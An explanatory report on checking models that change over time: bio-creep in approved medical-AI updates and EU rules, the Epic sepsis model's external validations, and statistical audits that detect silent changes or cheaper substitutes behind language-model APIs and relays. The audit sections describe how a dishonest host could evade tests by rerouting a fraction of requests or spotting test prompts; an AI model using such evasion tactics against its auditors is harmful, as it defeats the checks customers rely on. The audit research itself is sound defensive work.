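If the maker compares each update only with its predecessor, all five pass. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the original misses 100 and the fifth update misses 250. The fourth update would fail a comparison with the original. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep, and it can happen with drugs when each new one only has to be nearly as good as the last.

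Feng and colleagues show that requiring every update to improve something does not prevent it. In their rule, a new model *f*′ may replace *f* if, for every measure *m*ₖ with margin *ε*ₖ,

*m*ₖ(*f*′) ≥ *m*ₖ(*f*) − *ε*ₖ

and if *f*′ is strictly better than *f* on at least one measure. They simulated a maker whose updates each lost half the margin on one measure and gained a quarter of it on the other, alternating between sensitivity and specificity. With their margin of five points, the first update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 of specificity, and the second does the reverse. Each is acceptable compared with its predecessor, yet after two updates both measures are down by 1.25 points, and after ten they are down by 6.25. A maker could do this without meaning to, for example by repeatedly simplifying the model to make it cheaper.

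Comparing proposed models only with the original has a different weakness. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately declined and improved. By then almost any model was acceptable compared with the original, so this policy did about as badly as approving everything. Comparing with the latest version gave the best average performance in that simulation.

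The FDA recommends both comparisons, which prevents the decline from 90% to 75% and a sudden fall from a much-improved version. A slow decline from a peak can still pass both. If a device starts at 80%, improves to 92% and then loses three points in each of four updates, it ends at 80% again. Every update passes because none loses more than 10 points against its predecessor or does worse than the original, but patients have lost the whole improvement. Feng and colleagues avoid this by comparing each candidate with every version approved so far, which would reject the last update in the example because it is 12 points below the best version.

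As with Cursor's checkpoints, frequent updates also create more chances for a bad one to pass the tests. If each of 15 unacceptable updates has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one gets through is about 54%. One policy that Feng and colleagues propose makes each test stricter, to limit the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any run of 15 rounds. In simulations, their policies controlled bio-creep and still let most useful improvements through. But the limit is guaranteed only if the patient population stays the same, and hospitals retrain their models largely because their patient populations change.

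Afdideh and colleagues built a system that checks each retrained model against a fixed reference, and tried it on a model that predicts sepsis. After they mixed in data from another hospital, the model's sensitivity was 70.2%, compared with 72.3% for the original. This exceeded the system's minimum of 66%, but the drop was larger than the 1.5 points allowed against the reference, so the system flagged the model for clinical review. The next version's sensitivity was even lower, at 69.7%, but the system approved it. A fixed reference is clearly useful, but how well it works depends on the rules for applying it. The researchers constructed these episodes to trigger particular decisions, so theTest results provide little evidence of how often such losses occur in hospitals.

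A decline that the maker's tests miss may go unnoticed for a long time. The FDA's database of adverse events depends on reports of individual incidents, and Afdideh and colleagues note that a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as one. A doctor who sees one missed diagnosis cannot tell whether the original version of the device would have caught it. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use.

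### Testing again on the same patients

When every version is tested on the same patients, only the model changes, as when the invented bank's old loans are rerun. Even a modest study can then detect small differences between versions. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that reusing the patients is also far more efficient than commissioning a clinical study for each revision.

A maker risks gradually fitting its device to those particular patients. Suppose that a company builds ten candidate models, each with a true sensitivity of 41%, and tests them all on 83 patients with the disease. Each score has a standard error of about 5.4 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 49% on average, and the company might report an eight-point improvement that would not hold for new patients. Real candidates tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect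 but does not remove it.

The same thing can happen without deliberate selection. Engineers who study which patients version 1 got wrong can design version 2 to get them right, even if no patient from the test set enters the training data. There is no evidence that IMVARIA did either. It tested a single planned change, and its training data came from other patients. But each further version tested on the same 300 patients would make a good result less convincing.

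Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by testing each proposal only on data collected after the proposal was made. The FDA asks makers to explain how newer data will supplement or replace the old, so that the tests reflect current patients and care. A maker could sensibly keep the old test set to detect regressions and add data from new patients to estimate how well the device works now.

New data can have problems too, because doctors who have seen a device's output may treat the patient differently, as with the hospital models retrained on outcomes they had changed. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for early cancer, where the result affects what patients and doctors do next. It may then be impossible to measure what the test was supposed to predict. Data from the old patients don't have this problem, because their doctors had not seen the device's output.

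### The European Union's rules

In the European Union, two laws apply to most AI medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation covers safety and performance, and the AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Khan and Saeed (2026) stress in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the AI Act supplements the Medical Device Regulation rather than replacing it. Both laws require a conformity assessment, which checks before sale that the product meets the legal requirements.

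Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial under Article 43(4) if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

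This resembles a PCCP, but Afdideh and colleagues find that no EU law yet creates an equivalent procedure. A change that avoids a new assessment under the AI Act may still need one under the Medical Device Regulation. Carvalho and colleagues also criticise the term "substantial" as vague. If a retrained model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 87%, an American manufacturer can check the result against the minimum in its authorised plan, but a European manufacturer has to judge whether the loss affects compliance, and the Act gives no figure. Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on the subject.

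The exemption is also of limited use to a company that builds its device on another developer's general-purpose model. Khan and Saeed point out that the developer may retrain that model, which can change the device's clinical behaviour even though the hospital has done nothing. The company cannot easily describe such a change in advance, because the developer decides on it.

If a high-risk system keeps learning, Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires its developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The requirement clearly covers hospital models that learn from their own self-fulfilling predictions. It is less clear whether it covers models whose correct alarms prevent the outcomes they predict, because those alarms are not biased, even though a model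 retrained on the results will be.

These duties are not yet in force, because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit some of these requirements where medical device law already gives equivalent protection. Makers may need the extra time, because the tools for detecting such loops are immature. For example, Afdideh and colleagues developed a drift score that detects changes in a model's inputs, such as a different mix of patients, but it does not detect the changes that a successful alarm causes in how those inputs relate to outcomes.

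## The Epic sepsis model: hospitals relying on a proprietary score

A supplier's validation can also mislead a hospital when nobody has changed the model, if the supplier tested it on different patients or counted success differently. Hundreds of American hospitals have used a sepsis score from Epic Systems, which also supplies their patient-record software. Epic described the model in its documents as fairly accurate, but in 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases among their own hospital's patients.

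### What Epic supplied and what it disclosed

The first version of the model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) lists the model's inputs as demographics, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

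Epic included the sepsis model in its records software, so hospitals that used the software could adopt the model without buying a separate product. About 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software. By 2021 Epic counted 170 customers for the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three unnamed health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan researchers complained of "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic replied that administrators could see the full formula and inputs on their own systems, and that customers could read about the model's training and accuracy on a company website. Both descriptions can be true, because a hospital that bought the model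 had much more than black-box access, while outside researchers and patients had almost nothing to check.

Duke's Sepsis Watch, a rival model, came with a one-page fact sheet for clinicians, which *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) reproduces. The sheet instructed them to test the model on local data before using it, not to use it in intensive care without further evaluation, and to stop using it if its performance deteriorated.

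### The Michigan test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a relevant diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays involved sepsis. They treated a score of 6 or more as an alert. The table gives their results as rounded counts per 1,000 stays.

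| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 774 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity was 33% (22 of the 66 sepsis cases triggered an alert) and specificity was 83% (774 of the 934 other stays did not). The positive predictive value, or share of alerts that were correct, was 12% (22 of 181), so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The negative predictive value, or share of stays without an alert that had no sepsis, was 95%. Because sepsis is uncommon, a model that never raised an alert would score 93%.

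The model's AUC was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Most of the correct alerts were for patients who received timely antibiotics. The model flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset in only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis stays. That is about 5 per 1,000 of all hospital stays, or one for every 38 alerts.

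### Why Epic's figures were higher

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the discrepancy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and was not penalised for failing to predict cases they missed. Singh thought Epic's definition was the wrong one for hospitals and patients, but did not accuse the company of an error in its analysis.

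The model's inputs made this worse because they included clinicians' actions. Suppose a doctor notices at noon that a patient is feverish and confused, and orders antibiotics. At 12:15 the model processes the order and its score passes the alert threshold. With a laboratory result at 2:00, the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A test that compares the time of the alert with the time the definition was met would count this as a warning an hour and three-quarters early, although the doctor had acted before the alert.

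*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers evaluated the model three times on the same patients, changing only which predictions counted.

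| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order by a clinician | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the first row looks impressive, but it includes scores calculated after the patient already had sepsis. In the last row, the model does no better than chance when a warning would be most useful.

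The Epic model's reliance on clinicians' orders explains only part of the fall in its AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, because any model has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If the lack of early data lowered the Epic model's AUC by the same amount, it would account for more than half of the decline.

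The length of the observation period also affects these figures, because the researchers represented each stay by its highest score. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after five hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours and had many more chances to reach a high score. As a result, 0.62 probably understates the model's performance somewhat. Figures based on the whole stay are biased in the opposite direction, because patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours.

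### Epic's reply

Epic said the 2021 study had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's view that the threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one.

A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. A Michigan hospital committee had chosen the threshold of 6, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. Raising the threshold also delays the alerts. EHRIntelligence describes a study in which clinicians had acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached thresholds of 8 to 10.

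Epic had a stronger case about the 183 patients who received antibiotics late. It said the model would probably have caught them in real use. That is about four patients a week over the 318-day study, and staff would have had to respond to about 22 newly flagged patients a day to find them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each check takes and whether nurses still take the alerts seriously after a month in which seven out of eight were false.

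The company also told TechTarget that the model could identify patients up to four hours earlier than clinicians. It may do so for some patients, but a typical warning can be much shorter. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two county emergency departments in Houston and found a median warning time of zero minutes. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after its onset. Sensitivity was 15% when the researchers required sepsis to occur within six hours of an alert, but 41% when they counted alerts at any time in the stay.

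The first version's performance also varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.65, but in one of the underlying studies the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. In that study, the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

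One much more favourable hospital study found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after staff began receiving the model's alerts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that this before-and-after comparison has a high potential for bias. The hospital study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital watching more closely for sepsis may record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment were no better.

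### A second version, trained at each hospital

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of the regression, and Sepsis-3 instead of the billing codes. Sepsis-3 is a clinical definition that requires both organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Hospitals can also train version 2 on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1. The Houston hospitals had switched on version 1 in December 2022, a month after version 2 came out.

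*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1 and 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adapted version 2 to their own patients. Version 2 did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03. This is good evidence that version 2's predictions do more than reflect what clinicians already suspect.

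Two features of the study probably make the new version look better than it is. Staff were receiving its alerts, while version 1 ran in the background unseen. Researchers using Sepsis-3 identify a suspected infection by the orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help cause a patient to be counted as a sepsis case. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that sepsis rates had not changed significantly since the switch.

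The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the score then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so counting them as missed would lower a sensitivity of 60% to about 42%.

Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, to avoid the effect of live alerts. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses for quality reporting (2,366 cases), and 0.85 under the CDC's (3,881 cases). Discarding predictions made after the first order for cultures or antibiotics did not lower the Sepsis-3 AUC, but discarding those made after the first lactate test, a common early check for sepsis, lowered it to 0.75.

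The choice of patients mattered as much as the definition. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Almost none of those patients had sepsis, and it is easy to give a low score to someone with a minor problem such as a sprained ankle. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the decision is harder, the AUC was also 0.75.

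*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model without local training at three hospitals in the Boston area. The model had an AUC of 0.86 when judged in the usual way, by each patient's highest score. But for patients with sepsis, that method takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores any false alarms earlier in the stay, even though nurses do not know in advance which eight hours will matter. When the researchers instead tested at regular intervals how well the scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62.

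| Study of version 2 | Local training | AUC per stay | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

These results agree fairly well with Epic's own figures for version 2, which were 0.83 to 0.86 in one account and 0.84 to 0.88 in another. None of the three studies compared locally trained and untrained copies on the same patients, so they do not show how much local training helps. Even at the best site in the table, about three in four alerts were false alarms.

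### What a hospital can test for itself

A hospital can run the model silently on its own patients to measure how many cases the model would catch, how many alerts staff would receive and how early they would come. It can discard predictions made after the first clinical order, as Kamran and colleagues did, to check whether the score flags patients before doctors act. It can also choose its own threshold, since the right threshold varies between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory, in Georgia, one of 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients.

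Epic fixes the model's inputs, structure and training settings, so a hospital that suspects the medication data of causing trouble cannot simply remove them. A local test does not show how the original three health systems recorded sepsis, or whether other customers had poor results that they never published. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic staff as their source for Epic's first set of figures for version 2, so readers have no document to check.

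A silent test cannot show whether alerts save lives, because nobody acts on them. Showing that would take a trial, even with access to Epic's files. Silent testing is also harder once staff depend on a model. The four health systems in the 2026 comparison could not run both versions silently because they needed the alerts for patient care.

### Who can afford the test

Dutta and colleagues describe the work their evaluation took, but not its cost. The hospital group matched Epic's inputs to its own records, trained the model on about 250,000 encounters, and ran it for five and a half months without using the results. Staff wrote database queries for three definitions of sepsis and checked a sample of patient records by hand. The group includes two large academic centres with their own researchers. An editorial that Fierce Healthcare summarised in 2021 argued that health systems must pay for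 data scientists to do such work, and warned that more complex models might make local testing impossible for some health systems.

A small hospital also sees too few sepsis cases to measure the model's sensitivity precisely, a problem that money cannot easily solve. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 cases between them, an average of 51 each. With 51 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 370 cases, which one such hospital would need more than three years to collect. It could pool its patients with those of similar hospitals, but the pooled result might not suit any of them, given how far apart Michigan's and Emory's thresholds were.

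## Language models behind an API: detecting silent changes and substitutes

Hospitals could tell version 1 of Epic's sepsis model from version 2, but a company that rents a language model may not know when it has changed. The company usually reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests from one program to another, and sees only a model name, the text of each answer and a bill. The supplier can change what runs under that name, and a firm that resells access can save money by substituting something cheaper to run.

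### What can change behind a name

A supplier may retrain the weights or store the existing ones less precisely (quantisation). Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4 reduces their memory use by three-quarters but makes the answers somewhat worse. The supplier may also edit the system prompt, route some requests to a smaller model, or replace the model.

Many of these changes are legitimate, and customers may welcome the lower price that quantisation allows, but providers often don't tell them about the change. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Only two disclosed techniques that could alter the models' answers.

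### Pinned versions, aliases and retirements

OpenAI offers some models under two names. For example, `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` refers to a snapshot, a version fixed on that date, while `gpt-5-mini` is an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer snapshot. Deployers who use the alias get improvements without any work, but OpenAI chooses when the model changes. If they pin their software to a snapshot instead, they can test the next version before moving to it.

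Pinning works only while the supplier keeps the snapshot running. OpenAI classes its models as active, deprecated (still working, but with an announced end date) or shut down, and promises to email affected customers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, it told developers on 2 June 2026 that three image models would stop working on 1 December, which gave them about six months to choose and test a replacement. One of the three was `chatgpt-image-latest`, so names that always point to the newest version can be withdrawn too.

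The `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` snapshot is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the alias would remain available, which model it would then point to, and whether switching to it was safe. Switching might keep the customer's software running, but with a model the customer had not tested.

Providers can also update a model without changing its name. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API to write fewer long or bullet-heavy replies, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Most readers would probably call that an improvement, but it could have broken a program that turned the model's bullet points into a table.

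### How ChatGPT's answers changed in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the answers of the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the same questions. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether a number was prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
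| Wrote code that passed once surrounding text was removed | 52% | 70% |
| Correct answers on a US medical exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

In the coding tests, the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only, and the marks stopped the code from running. With the marks removed, the June code was better than the March code. An automated system that ran each answer directly would have failed far more often with the June version, even though a programmer copying code from a chat window might have noticed only the improvement.

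The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected to reports that GPT-4 had declined, because a model may have a capability it does not show in response to a particular prompt. The study's first version had tested only prime numbers. According to the essay, the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so a change in guessing looked like a collapse in mathematical skill.

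Chen and colleagues' revised version, the source of the figures above, used 500 primes and 500 composites. The March model still scored 84%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The June version did not follow this instruction, and the average reply fell from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the measured decline therefore came from a change in how the model responded to the instruction, and the results do not show that it had lost an ability.

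Software built on a model depends on the model's behaviour as well as its capability. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Misra, who had used GPT to build data interfaces, says that after an unannounced change "your whole application that you built on top starts misbehaving". An average score can also hide much of the change. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four points although 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones.

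### Testing whether two models are the same

Some differences between two sets of answers arise by chance. When Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's answers differed between runs. Between the two versions, 27% of answers differed, far more than chance would explain.

Gao and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a formal test. Let *P* be the distribution of answers from a trusted reference, such as the weights Meta published, and *Q* the distribution from the API. The null hypothesis is that *P* = *Q*. Rejecting it when it is true is a false alarm, and the tester sets the allowed rate of false alarms, commonly 5%. The test's power is its chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when *P* and *Q* differ.

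Model equality testing then works as follows:

1. Choose some prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 unfinished Wikipedia passages in five languages.
2. Collect about ten continuations of each passage from the reference and ten from the API.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same character.
4. Calculate *D* = *A*(*P*, *P*) + *A*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2*A*(*P*, *Q*), where *A* is the average number of matches between answers from the two sources in brackets.
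5. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate *D*, many times over. Reject the null hypothesis if the real *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled values.

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two API answers match at 14, and a reference answer and an API answer match at 9. Then *D* = 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If all the answers came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and *D* would be close to zero.

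In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with watermarked text. It also used a model's continuations of Wikipedia passages to detect that the model had been fine-tuned on computer code. This is useful to deployers because retraining for one task can affect answers to quite different prompts.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama endpoints (models offered by particular hosts) and flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta released. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, had co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts, whose endpoints all passed. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so others can easily check the results.

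A flag does not show that an endpoint is worse. On a coding test, larger values of *D* were only moderately associated with larger differences in accuracy (*R*² = 0.39).

### One ordinary question at a time

Sending the same prompt ten times may reveal to an API's host that it is being tested. A dishonest host could then answer the test prompts with the real model and other users' prompts with a cheaper one. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this by sending each prompt to the API only once and taking their prompts from real users' conversations.

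The tester also runs a genuine copy of the model locally and collects 100 answers to each prompt from it. The local model scores every answer by how far down its own list of likely next tokens each word or fragment stood. (The score is the average logarithm of that position.) A high score means that the answer would be unusual coming from the genuine model. The tester then finds where the API's answer falls among the *m* local answers:

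*r* = (number of local answers with lower scores + *U* × number with equal scores) / *m*

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API runs the genuine model, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 prompts, about ten values should land in each tenth of the range. If 30 land in the top tenth, the API is giving too many answers that the genuine model would rarely give. A standard test, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures how far the values are from an even spread.

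The rank test usually had more power than model equality testing with the same number of API requests, but both mostly missed mild quantisation. Its power, averaged over every share of requests that a host might reroute, was 39% to 64% against 4-bit versions of three models and only 5% to 13% against 8-bit versions. Power of 5% is no better than chance here, because the false-alarm rate was also 5%.

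Zhu and colleagues also found that model equality testing falsely flagged the Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face in every trial, because the host left out a space at the start of each answer. The missing space shifted every character by one position, so matching text no longer lined up. With the space restored, the test flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

### Why partial substitution is hard to see

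A host can keep much of the saving from a cheaper model by using it for only some requests. Suppose the genuine model gets 5% of a tester's questions wrong and the cheap substitute gets 30% wrong. The tester asks 200 questions and raises an alarm at 16 or more mistakes. An honest host would trigger this alarm about 4% of the time.

| Requests sent to the substitute | Expected mistakes in 200 | Chance of an alarm |
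|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 19% |
| 10% | 15 | 43% |
| 25% | 22.5 | 95% |
| All | 60 | Almost 100% |

A host that rerouted every request would almost certainly fail the test, while one that rerouted a tenth of them would pass more often than not. Asking more questions helps, but the tester might need thousands to detect rerouting of only 2% or 3% of requests.

The calculation also assumes that every honest host has an error rate of exactly 5%. Suppose one honest host uses a different system prompt, which raises its error rate to 7.5%. The tester could not distinguish it from a host that secretly reroutes 10% of requests, and the test would wrongly flag it 43% of the time. To keep that false-alarm rate below 5%, the tester would have to raise the alarm threshold to 22 mistakes, which would also reduce the chance of catching the dishonest host to below 5%.

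### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

Hosts choose different system prompts, numerical precisions and temperatures (which control how random the output is), often without documenting them. A test that compares a host with a single reference configuration treats all such choices as evidence of substitution. Two methods published in 2026 address this problem differently.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of an obscure chemical. The best questions are ones that the official model answers consistently and other models answer differently. The official model's answer doesn't have to be correct. These answers tend to stay the same when the system prompt or temperature changes, whereas the wording of a paragraph does not.

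For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers kept 681 questions. When they asked the official model again, its answers differed from the earlier ones 4.3% of the time. From that rate, they calculate an upper limit on how often the model normally disagrees with itself, here a little over 6%. A host fails the test if its answers differ from the stored ones more often than that limit and chance could explain.

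Across 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in the 16 controls, in which the researchers tested a model against itself. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. Another 28 retests in September 2026 also produced no false alarms, which makes a rate that high much less likely.

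Fang and colleagues also compared methods under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents. Their method detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 honest cases. Model equality testing also detected all 60 but flagged 29 of the 30 honest cases. The comparison is a little unfair, because model equality testing is designed to detect any change in the answers, including one caused by a new system prompt. A deployer checking whether its validated behaviour still holds may want an alarm for such a change, but a customer accusing a host of fraud would not.

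KBF's tolerance means it can miss changes to a model. It passed all nine quantised versions that the researchers tried, although a more sensitive question-by-question comparison found statistically significant differences in four of them.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for partial substitution. The tester runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each API answer is under that model. An unusual temperature or system prompt tends to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, while a substitute adds a few very surprising ones. The test first finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still over three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

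To set the alarm threshold, the researchers simulated honest hosts with 16 to 19 different configurations and used the highest threshold that any of them needed. For short answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the test raises an alarm if more than 7 of 200 answers are too surprising. On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When the simulations left out settings that discourage repetition, the test wrongly flagged Qwen's own developer in up to 27% of audits.

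When 10% of requests were rerouted and 200 answers were tested, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the rerouting in 13 of 16 settings. The table shows some of the results.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
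| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a sibling | 89% | 100% |

The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect, and a host would probably have it available. In the worst case, which involved long answers from the developer's own platform, doubling the number of requests did not improve detection. The researchers built these mixtures themselves from real answers, so the results show what the test can detect but not how often hosts cheat.

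When the researchers set thresholds for the two older tests by the same rule, neither test falsely flagged more than 0.5% of honest hosts, but both never detected 10% substitution by the main substitutes. Fang and colleagues had found that model equality testing flagged nearly every honest host. The results are compatible because Fang and colleagues calibrated the test to a single configuration, while the researchers calibrated it to the whole range of honest configurations.

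### What relays deliver

A relay is a company that accepts requests, forwards them to a model's provider and returns the answers. Customers use relays for lower prices, convenient payment or access to models unavailable in their region. A relay can read and alter everything that passes through it.

Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six relay platforms and flagged seven, six of which were advertised as Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The low-priced version failed on five of these platforms, and the higher-priced version failed on one.

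*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that sold access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. The test used questions that the official models usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. Seven of the ten low-priced relays gave significantly different results from the official API for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the sample was not random, so the link with price is plausible but unproven.

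Some of the differences were large. The model that one low-priced relay sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official model answered all of them correctly. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. One relay that charged the official price had matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round but scored about 25 percentage points below it in the second, so a customer who had tested it only once, before signing up, would have missed the drop.

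A relay that passed both rounds may still have been substituting models for some requests. In simulations, a relay that sent a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, was flagged only 4% of the time, compared with 78% when it sent half.

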